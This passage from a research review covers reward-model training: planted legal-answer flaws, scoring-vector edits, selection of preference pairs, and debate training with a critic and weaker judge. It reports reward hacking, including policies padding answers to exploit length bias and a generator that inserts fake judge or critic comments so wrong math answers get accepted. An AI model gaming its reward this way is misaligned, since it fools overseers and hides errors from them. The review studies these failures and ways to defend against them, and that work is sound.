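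This is a prediction, because Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train any policies. They also report how often each answer won but not by how much. A small margin could be enough to produce the predicted effect. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the caveat-free answer by e³, or about 20.

The best support comes from an experiment on formatting in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which tested reward models on 200 pairs, each containing a response with a list and the same response with only the list formatting removed. A reward model trained on data without any lists preferred the version with the list 51.0% of the time. Adding pairs in which the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the training data, raised this to 77.5%. The bias measured on matched pairs carried over to policies trained against reward models biased in this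 way, which used more lists and bold text. This increase was fastest when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score. No one has yet tested whether removing caveats has the same effect as adding bullet points.

### Removing a direction from the scoring vector

*HARVE* is also the name of a repair that needs no further training. Each of the eight reward models turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the final hidden state h, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them:

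r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

The repair changes only the weights w, the final scoring vector. For each reward model, the researchers picked the three or four kinds of flaw that it handled worst on 157 training pairs. Within each kind, they kept the pairs that fooled the model, meaning those in which the flawed copy got the higher reward. They subtracted the good answer's hidden state from the flawed copy's and averaged the results. This average is a direction in the space of hidden states, along which the model's representation moves when a flaw succeeds. If P·w is the part of w that lies along these directions, the new scoring vector is

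w_new = w − α · P·w

where α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with w = (2, 1), a good answer at (3, 1) and a flawed copy at (2, 4). The good answer scores 7 and the copy 8. The shift from the good answer to the copy is (−1, 3), and the part of w along that shift is (−0.1, 0.3). Subtracting that part once gives w = (2.1, 0.7), and both answers score 7. Subtracting it 1.25 times (α = 1.25) gives w = (2.125, 0.625), so the good answer still scores 7 and the copy drops to 6.75.

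In general, setting α = 1 removes the whole component and gives the average successful flaw the same reward as the good answer. Only a larger α puts the good answer ahead. The researchers chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edited model penalises movement in these directions instead of ignoring it. If one of the directions partly represents confidence, the edited model would also penalise a confident, correct answer.

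### Gains and losses against fine-tuning

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each reward model on the same 157 pairs, mixed with three or five times as many general preference pairs. The table shows the average over the eight models for the five-to-one mixture, which did better on the targeted flaws.

| Reward model | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
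| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| Edited | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

The edit did best on the targeted flaws for all eight models. Liu, Bo and colleagues put its average gain over the original models at 21.1 points, but the gains they list for each model average 24.0 points. They also write that accuracy on the other flaws rose for every model, but it fell for three in their results, by up to 1.9 points. Fine-tuning beat the edit on the other flaws for five models.

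The gain on RM-Bench comes largely from one model, RM-Mistral, which improved by 20.7 points. The other seven gained about 3 points on average. The researchers also looked at RM-Bench when they chose α, so the benchmark isn't a fully independent test.

The comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage. The researchers tuned the strength of the edit separately for each model but used one learning rate for all the fine-tuning, and they froze the scoring vector, which is the part the edit changes. With only 157 relevant pairs and three passes through the data, the fine-tuned models often barely changed. RM-Mistral changed more, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the targeted flaws from 67.9% to 84.5%, not far below the edit's 90.3%. The experiment shows that the edit works well with very few examples, but a developer with thousands of pairs might still get better results from fine-tuning.

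The directions are also uncertain because each is based on few examples. The average is nine pairs that fooled the model, and four of the 31 directions are based on only three.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, tested a related edit by training policies. It edited the scoring vector of RM-Mistral to reduce the model's reliance on general features such as length, confidence and flattery. A small Qwen policy wrote 274 words per answer before training, 331 after training against the original reward model, and 285 after training against the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers slightly higher in quality when the policy was trained against the edited model, 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29. With a Llama policy, the ratings were almost the same, 4.01 and 4.02. The policies answered general requests, so it is unknown whether an edit aimed at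 legal flaws would preserve a policy's caveats.

### One author for all the flaws

GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed copies, while attorneys wrote or revised the good answers. Authorship therefore predicts the label, as it does in LMCA, and matching the answers' length doesn't change that. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize GPT-5-mini's phrasing without learning to evaluate the legal content.

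The confound could also distort the benchmark's results. In *ExpertGenQA* (2025), having a language model rephrase questions raised their scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, even above those of questions written by experts, although the content hadn't changed. If GPT-5-mini's rewriting has a similar effect, some reward models may have scored a flawed copy higher because of its wording. That can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-5-mini also wrote the copies with reversed burdens, and the models rejected 97% of those. But wording could change the result when the flaw is slight, such as a single missing "likely".

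The edit has the same weakness. The average shift from good answers to flawed copies includes any other changes GPT-5-mini makes when it rewrites a text. The researchers checked whether the edit merely removes a preference for long, elaborate prose. They estimated a style direction by comparing long and short answers. Removing that direction alone lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, whereas removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. But they estimated the style direction from good answers only, so it doesn't capture those other changes.

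Results on pairs by other writers are more informative. On the LLMBar pairs in which one response answers the wrong question, the edit raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 72.5%. On those in which polished writing hides an error, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.7%. Both changes are small compared with the 24-point gain on GPT-5-mini's copies. But the LLMBar pairs also contain different flaws, so the comparison can't show how much of the larger gain depends on the author. One way to find out would be to have GPT-5-mini rewrite the good answers too, without adding a flaw, so that both answers in each pair have the same last author.

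Some pairs also differ in more than one respect. Liu, Bo and colleagues print an example in which a tenant with unreliable heating and recurring mould asks about defences against eviction and the procedural steps to take. The good answer cites no authorities. The flawed copy adds a fabricated Pennsylvania case and a California statute, but also omits most of the procedural steps, such as filing a response with the court on time. A reward model could therefore pick the better answer for its completeness without detecting the fabricated case. A model trained on many such pairs could also learn to penalise citations, which would be undesirable for legal work. It would be safer to include citations in both answers and have only the good answer's citations support its claims.

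Citations also made the paired answers differ in length. They contain few words but many tokens, the units a model processes, and in the training pairs, copies with made-up or superfluous citations were about 28 to 44 tokens longer than the originals.

### Planted flaws and real ones

A model that catches planted flaws may miss the ones that occur naturally. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested this in hardware design by having twelve language models review 42 designs. Each design had one bug that a language model had made while writing the code and one that the researchers had planted by changing a single operator. Out of 504 chances to catch each kind, the reviewers missed the real bug 28 times and the planted one 9 times. The paper suggests that real bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

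*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap in systems that answer questions by querying a database. Checks that relied on a language-model judge withheld 70–90% of the answers with planted errors, but the full score withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system produced itself. The score also withheld at least a third of the correct answers, so it barely separated these errors from correct work.

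Neither study is about law, and the law students who reviewed RewardHackBench rejected or revised copies whose flaws were too obvious. But a policy in training poses a harder test than either kind of flaw. GPT-5-mini wrote its copies to match a description of a flaw, whereas training favours whichever flaws the policy's own reward model misses, including kinds outside the benchmark's eight. The results on RewardHackBench are therefore better read as a list of known weaknesses than as an estimate of how often a reward model would miss a trained policy's bad answers.

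Planting more realistic errors may not be enough either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted multiplication mistakes covered nearly all the mistakes the model made on its own, but training on them didn't teach it to correct its own work.

### Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data

With more examples, developers can train a reward model on altered copies instead of editing the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five general features. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned reward models on 500 to 1,000 of the new pairs per feature. The table shows the percentage-point changes in how often the reward models chose the response with the feature and how often they disagreed with the human majority.

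| Feature | Choice of the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Training weakened the reward models' preference for every feature, including those they had not overvalued. This reduced their disagreement with people on vagueness and jargon. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, while the reward models had chosen it 47.5% of the time before training. For length, the figures were 33.7% and 60.1%. The reward models had already chosen versions with lists about as often as people did, and versions with flattery slightly less often. Training therefore increased their disagreement with people on these two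 features, although the increases are within the margin of error.

A reward model can overcorrect when the altered response loses in every training pair, because it learns that the feature is bad and sees no examples of where it belongs. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which has a model discover the features to correct, builds its training pairs in the same one-sided way. *One Bias After Another* found overcorrection in several recent, widely used reward models. They were trained on data meant to remove the preference for long answers, and they tend to choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

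Correcting one bias can also leave others in place or make them worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after its developers fine-tuned it on data designed to remove several biases, but not biases towards formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

A reward model could do well on Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs by giving lower scores to text that GPT-4o had rewritten, but not on their test pairs, where GPT-4o had rewritten both responses.

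Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also protect the training data. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites some answers to be worse on one quality and others to be better. The worsened answers lose to their originals and the improved ones win, so having been rewritten no longer predicts the label. For the legal pairs, GPT-5-mini would have to repair flawed answers as well as damage good ones.

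Their method also adds ties. It places two answers under an unrelated question, where neither is any use, and trains the reward model to score them equally. With Δ as the difference between the two rewards, the loss on such a pair is

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest when Δ = 0. If the answer about the wet floor and its flawed copy both appeared under a request for a pancake recipe, the burden of proof would be irrelevant, but GPT-5-mini's phrasing would still be there. A reward model that marked the copy down for its phrasing would pay for it on this pair. The developer doesn't need to know which habits of phrasing are the problem, and doesn't need to find two equally good answers to the same question, which is the hard part of building ties for essays.

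On RewardBench, this training raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model from 79.1% to 85.5%, compared with 83.5% for an earlier data augmentation method. Every version with ties did better than the version with only the improved and worsened answers. In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 rated the new reward model's choice better than the ordinary one's on 44.8% of prompts and worse on 21.9%, with ties on the rest. Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy against the new reward model, and best-of-32 sampling moves the distribution of responses by only 2.5 nats. The method also relies on a language model to identify what makes an answer good. For a legal question, that model would have to identify "in most states" as a necessary qualification.

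## Choosing which of a model's responses to compare

To make a matched pair, a developer starts with a good answer and makes a planned change to it. Most preference pairs are less controlled, because the developer takes two responses to a prompt and asks an annotator which is better. Generating responses costs far less than having experts read them, so a developer can generate a hundred responses to a prompt and pay for a label on only one pair. How much the reward model learns from that label depends on where the two responses came from and how much they differ in quality.

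### Four sources of responses

Responses from the current policy contain the mistakes it makes now. If a policy that answers legal questions has started to drop caveats, some of its answers will still have them and others won't, so an annotator can penalise the omission. But a weak policy's answers may all be bad in much the same way, and comparing them would then teach the reward model little about good answers.

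Developers usually also have earlier checkpoints of the policy, whose responses resemble the current ones but lack any habits the policy has picked up since. Comparing old responses with new ones is risky too, because if the new ones are usually better, anything else that changed between the checkpoints, such as length, is confounded with quality.

Other models provide a wider range of quality and style. People can write better answers than the policy can, but they are slow and expensive. If people write most of the good answers and models write most of the bad ones, authorship predicts the label, as it does in LMCA and the legal pairs.

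### Seventeen models and 6,400 annotators

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 40,476 response pairs covering general requests, science and engineering, programming, and tasks in 13 languages other than English. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and three to five people compared the answers. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Those judging science answers needed a relevant degree, and those judging programs needed work experience in software engineering. They could search the internet but could not use language models.

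Each annotator gave a score from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The researchers averaged the three scores closest to one another, but dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. On the remaining pairs, agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The filtering accounts for much of that agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure on an earlier collection, where agreement among the raw scores was 0.489. Keeping the closest three scores and dropping disputed pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping near-ties raised it to 0.878.

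Suppose five annotators give scores of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 3 and records that response 2 is better, so the two annotators who preferred response 1 don't affect the label. This is a sensible way to remove careless scores, but if those two had noticed an invented citation that the others missed, the filter would discard the only correct scores. That is a serious risk with hard legal or conceptual questions. On such questions, LMCA's experts discussed their disagreements instead of filtering out scores.

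The filter also cannot remove a bias that most annotators share. In the three English parts of the collection, the preferred responses were 9 to 19% longer on average than the rejected ones and had more headings, bold text and lists. In the multilingual part, they were only 4% longer.

### When the policy moves beyond the pairs

Fitting a reward model corrects its mistakes on the training pairs, because those mistakes raise the loss, but it doesn't correct mistakes about kinds of response that the pairs don't contain. Training the policy then moves it towards whichever of those responses the reward model overrates. Off-policy pairs therefore leave the reward model least reliable on the responses the policy is moving towards.

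Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English pairs and another on the multilingual pairs, then used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. None of the 17 models in the pool was a Llama model, so both reward models had learned from off-policy pairs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard before this training.

| Pairs used for the reward model | Length of preferred responses compared with rejected ones | Change in the policy's response length | Arena-Hard after training |
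|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 to 19% longer | +238% to +279% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 4% longer | −5% to 0% | 69.8 |

With the English reward model, the policy's answers on Arena-Hard grew from about 3,000 to 10,200 characters. The preferred responses in the English pairs averaged only 1,800 to 2,300 characters, so they provided very little evidence about whether a 10,000-character answer is better than a 5,000-character one. Both reward models lacked such evidence, but only the English one had learned to prefer length strongly enough to lead the policy to write such long answers.

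One prompt asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The trained policy added a lesson on the notation, a line-by-line explanation of the tune, a list of software for playing it and tips on composing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy was exploiting the reward model's preference for longer responses, though they also suggest that beginners might welcome the extra material. Language models judged the benchmarks, so the higher scores don't show how much of the added text was padding.

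### Collecting new pairs as the policy changes

The obvious remedy is to keep collecting pairs during training. The developer pauses training, samples new responses from the policy, has annotators compare them, refits the reward model and resumes training. Partway through the English run, annotators could have compared a 5,000-character answer with a 10,000-character one, and might well have preferred the shorter. Gao and colleagues fitted curves that imply a gain from repeated collection, but they did not test this.

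Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, note that developers often assemble pairs in batches because coordinating human annotators repeatedly is costly. Labelling with language models is much cheaper. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, estimate that GPT-4o could label ten public collections, about 850,000 pairs in all, for roughly $2,000. Generating the responses would cost about $3,700.

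Researchers who collect pairs repeatedly often use a reward model to label them. But if the same reward model labels every round, the new pairs add no information about what people want. From these pairs, the policy learns how that reward model ranks the policy's latest responses, including any it ranks wrongly.

Another approach is to sample from the policy only once, before training. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes this for research agents, which answer questions through many steps of searching and reading. The starting model attempted each task several times, and the researchers paired its two best attempts with its two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs. The pairs were on-policy at first but became less so as training changed the policy. A survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), warns that fixed datasets may miss failures that appear only when the policy generates its own responses.

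### On-policy and off-policy pairs compared

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds by direct preference optimisation, using every order of on-policy and off-policy pairs. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a public collection. PairRM, an existing preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

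| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three models at the start, always gained more from its own responses than from other models'. Zephyr did best when it began with other models' responses and then switched to its own. Phi-2 always did better with other models' responses, but its scores hardly changed, so its results are not very informative.

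Sun and colleagues think a weak policy needs varied examples first and good ones later. To test this, they trained Zephyr on off-policy pairs that Llama-3 wrote, which were better but less varied than the UltraFeedback pairs. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses and far less than the 12.7 from UltraFeedback. When the first round used UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points in the second, compared with 3.0 from more UltraFeedback pairs and 12.5 from Zephyr's own responses. Better responses therefore helped in the second round even when another model had written them, though less than Zephyr's own.

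The researchers also propose a rule for when to switch to on-policy pairs. PairRM compares the policy's responses with those in the fixed collection, and the developer switches once the policy's responses win more than half the comparisons. The rule correctly indicated the more useful source for eight of the nine starting points in the table. Switching can still give poor results. With a different loss function, the sequence that brought Llama-3 to 40.6 left it at 12.7.

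These results show which pairs help a policy win comparisons judged by a language model. PairRM stayed the same and the policies learned directly from the pairs, so the results don't show which pairs make a reward model harder to exploit.

### How much a label can teach

A weak policy's responses may also be too similar for comparisons between them to be very informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can calculate how the value of a label depends on the gap between the two responses.

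Suppose that reward depends on a single feature, such as the strength of an argument, with a true weight w of 1. If the better response leads by g on this feature, its reward is also higher by g, and an annotator prefers it with probability

p = σ(w·g)

Let a be 1 if the annotator picks the better response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is

a·ln p + (1 − a)·ln(1 − p)

and its derivative with respect to w is g(a − p). At the true weight, this derivative averages zero, and its variance is

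information = g²·p(1 − p)

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. With n such pairs, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√(n × information).

| Gap g | Labels that are right | Information per label | Standard error with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
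| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The best pairs have a gap near 2.4, where annotators are right about 92% of the time. At a gap of 0.2, annotators do little better than chance, and after 100 labels the standard error is as large as the weight. Matching the precision of 100 labels at a gap of 2.4 would take about 4,400 labels at this smaller gap. At a gap of 6, the better response almost always wins, so each label adds little information.

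Han and colleagues analyse the choice of pairs for policies with many features. They prove that the loss in quality from learning with n labels is proportional to 1/n times a quantity that depends on the chosen pairs, and that no method of learning from those labels can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their measure of a pair's value leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which changes only the constants because they assume that rewards are bounded. With a single feature, the pair with the widest gap always scores highest on their measure, so the measure is a poor guide when some gaps are very wide.

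In their simulations with known rewards, the method nevertheless came closer to the best policy than choosing pairs at random did. Choosing pairs according to how often the starting policy would produce the responses did worst, and more labels barely helped. A policy's most common responses therefore aren't necessarily the most informative to compare.

In a test on film reviews, GPT-2-large wrote eight responses to each of 175 prompts, and the researchers used one pair per prompt. The pairs they chose gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than arbitrary pairs. They also used their method to pick half of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 preferred responses from a small model trained on this half more often than responses from one trained on an arbitrary half.

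### Wide gaps bring confounds

The one-feature calculation assumes that the responses differ only in the quality being judged. In practice, a response that is much better in substance is usually also longer, more polished or written by a different model.

Suppose the better response in every pair scores 2 points higher on both substance and polish. A reward model that gives a weight of 1 to substance and 0 to polish predicts that the better response wins 88% of the time. A model that gives each a weight of 0.5 makes the same prediction, as does one that gives 0 to substance and 1 to polish. All three fit such pairs equally well, however many are collected, but a policy trained against the polish-only model would earn no extra reward for a better argument.

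Adding matched pairs that differ by 2 on substance and not at all on polish would separate the three reward models, because they would predict 88%, 73% and 50% for those pairs. For ordinary pairs, a developer has to weigh the information in a wide gap against the confounds that come with it, and the formula measures only the information.

### Twenty-one kinds of pair

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Finding the Sweet Spot*, 2025) tested how far apart in reward the paired responses should be by training a policy on each of many kinds of pair. Developers commonly sample about five responses per prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 45.2 with five samples to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400, even though more samples should provide better preferred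 responses.

To find out why, the researchers sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models. For each prompt, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards. They picked the responses with the lowest and highest rewards, and the five closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so the researchers built 21 sets of training pairs for each model. They trained one policy on each set by direct preference optimisation, 84 in total.

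In most cases, the best results came from preferring the response at μ + 2σ and rejecting the one at μ − 2σ. Pairs with small gaps did badly. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt, with these results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Rejected response | Preferred response: highest reward | Preferred response: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0 | 39.4 |
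| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

A medium gap is best, as in the information formula, but the reason must be different. The formula describes annotators who sometimes pick the worse response, whereas here the response with the higher reward was always labelled as preferred. Xiao and colleagues suggest that very wide gaps provide little training signal and cause the policy to overfit to outliers. Pairing the responses with the highest and lowest rewards did give the lowest training loss, despite producing worse policies.

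The size of the reward gap can't fully explain the scores. Pairing the highest reward with μ − 2σ scored 49.1, while pairing μ + 2σ with the lowest reward scored 39.4. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 400 lie about 3σ from the mean, so both gaps are about 5σ. Unless the distribution has a much longer tail at the bottom, the lower score is due to the lowest response itself. The worst of 400 attempts may often be broken in some unusual way, such as repeating itself or stopping early, and a policy gains little from learning to avoid failures it almost never produces.

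The researchers' practical recipe is to use the response with the highest reward among all the samples as the preferred one and the response with the lowest reward among five random samples as the rejected one. They intend the rejected response to approximate μ − 2σ, though the lowest of five normal draws averages only 1.2σ below the mean. Judging by the table, this difference should matter little. More samples generally improved results with this recipe, up to 200. The gain over the usual method may still be modest. The best result with the highest reward as the preferred response was 49.1, while earlier researchers had reached 48.2 on the same model with only five samples per prompt.

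### When a reward model labels the pairs it selects

In these experiments, a reward model chose the two responses to compare and decided which was better. When there is no answer key to check its choices, its errors become labels, and the policy learns them as if they were correct.

Drawing more samples per prompt makes this worse. If the policy writes a certain kind of bad response once in every 1,000 attempts, that kind rarely appears among five samples, but it appears among 400 samples for 33% of prompts. If the reward model gives it the highest score, it becomes the preferred response whenever it appears. Choosing the best of 400 is best-of-n sampling with a KL divergence of 5.0 nats from the policy, so the preferred responses can be over-optimised before the policy trains on them.

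Taking the response closest to μ + 2σ should reduce the danger, since it skips responses with extreme rewards. On AlpacaEval, this scored slightly higher than taking the response with the highest reward (50.7 to 49.1), but the benchmark has only 805 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Taking the response closest to μ + 2σ also doesn't protect against a bias that affects all the rewards, such as a preference for confident answers. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a strong reward model and that an inaccurate one could produce biased policies.

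The reward model can select the pairs without circularity if someone more reliable labels them. Cooper and colleagues did this by using disagreements between judges to choose critiques for experts to rate. Han and colleagues also choose pairs before anyone has labelled them. Selection mistakes can still leave gaps in the collection, but they don't make the labels wrong. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also avoids the circularity because people chose the winners, though its pairs still reflect those people's preference for longer answers.

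### Preferring the text that came next

Fan and colleagues build preference pairs from web pages about mathematics, without annotators or a labelling model. They cut the pages into passages and split each passage into a 512-token beginning and a 1,024-token continuation. The beginning is the prompt, its true continuation is the preferred response, and the continuations of the other passages in the same batch are the rejected responses. A batch of 32 passages therefore yields 32 × 31 = 992 pairs.

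This design completely removes some confounds. All the continuations have the same length, and each is preferred once, after its own beginning, and rejected 31 times, after the others. A reward model that scored continuations on style alone could therefore do no better than chance. To do better, it has to use how the continuation relates to the prompt. Srivastava and colleagues' ties under unrelated questions work in a similar way.

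If the rejected continuations come from pages about other subjects, a reward model can still pick the right one by matching the topic. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.8 points when the researchers split passages only between sentences, and by 7.7 points when they allowed splits in the middle of a sentence. They explain that the first method discarded many passages, so those left in a batch came from unrelated pages, while the second often put several passages from one page in the same batch, which made the rejected continuations harder to rule out. But splitting a sentence creates another shortcut, because a reward model can look for the continuation that completes it.

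The resulting reward models are useful but not strong. One built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 36.2% on RewardBench 2, where untrained versions averaged about 26%. The best, built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 57.0%.

That reward model also improved policies in mathematics, but most of the improvement may not have come from the web text. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a small Llama policy's score rose from 26.8% to 42.0% when it was trained against that reward model. The same policy reached 39.9% when trained against the Qwen model with a randomly initialised scoring layer, before the Qwen model had seen any pairs. In the other three combinations of policy and benchmark, training the reward model on web text added about one point. This strengthens the doubt about Yin and colleagues' mathematics scores, which almost any reasonable reward might have raised.

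Because the Bradley-Terry loss lets individual rewards become very large, Fan and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of each reward. Without this penalty, the reward model still gained 6.4 points on RewardBench 2. But when it had to pick the best of several solutions to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell as the number of solutions grew, eventually dropping below that of a random choice. With the penalty, accuracy rose and then levelled off.

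The researchers say the method could apply to any web text, but they trained only on mathematics. The label records which text came next, and this is a better guide to quality on a page of correct mathematics than in a debate about free will. If a forum post begins with a bad argument, the text that follows may well defend it, and the reward model would learn to prefer that defense to a sound objection from elsewhere on the page.

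## Adding an opponent that argues against the response

Even if a developer chooses the preference pairs carefully, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it, until someone collects new labels. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit its flaws unless training includes something to prevent this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a judge's verdicts provide the reward.) They propose adding an opponent model that argues against each response before the judge decides. The opponent trains alongside the policy, so it can learn to expose new flaws as they appear.

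Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of training, called debate, in 2018. They hoped that a judge who can't check a whole answer could still settle one disputed point in it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A critic objects that one function returns the wrong value, the programmer cites a library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version of the library behaves differently. The judge then only has to check the version.

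### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

The paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played two roles with different prompts. As the generator, it wrote a solution to a mathematics problem. As the critic, it wrote a critique of that solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and judged whether the generator's final answer was correct. The researchers sampled this verdict eight times. The generator's reward, r, was the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

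The judge stayed fixed during training and, on its own, solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers wanted this setup to imitate a developer using an older model to train a newer one, which they expect to become common.

Debate is meant for questions without an answer key, but measuring whether it works requires known answers. The researchers therefore used problems with known answers, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In the debate training, they used the answers only to track accuracy. For comparison, they trained one policy with the judge but no critic, and another with the true answers as the reward.

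They also tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 650 of those and 30 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.68 and the coefficient is 0.81. If the generator then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 690 right answers and 240 wrong ones. The generator solves no more problems than before, but the average reward rises to 0.93 while the coefficient falls to 0.33.

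### Accuracy with and without the critic

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, the same pattern Gao and colleagues had found with ordinary reward models. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when the critic was added, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
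| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. This figure is imprecise because the researchers trained on the true answers only once. At 75.9%, the low end of that run's 95% interval, the recovered share would be about two thirds. An equal error in the other direction would make it about one third.

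The debate run's lack of a decline matters more than its two extra points at the peak. Only someone with the answer key would have known to stop the judge-only run at 72.6%. A developer training on legal questions would see the reward rise throughout and have no reason to stop at any particular step, so the policy would end up with whatever accuracy was left. With debate, stopping late made little difference to accuracy.

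Slower training could explain part of this stability. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the generator, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. But the debate policy still passed the judge-only policy's best accuracy and levelled off about 40% of the way through training, so it was not just at an earlier stage of the same rise and fall.

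The responses differed too. With the judge alone, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its responses contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The generator assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may arrive later or may already have been typed. The judge accepted the response, which also contained remarks such as "Easy win" and "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in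 the prompts).

The policy trained by debate didn't develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the generator's solution relied on a cubic equation having three real roots. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that the equation has only one real root at the value the generator had chosen, and the judge rejected the answer.

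### How the critic exploits the judge

The critic also trains against a fixed judge and can exploit it. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the judge overrated long critiques, so critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Once a critic wins regardless of the solution, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, and the generator can't learn from it.

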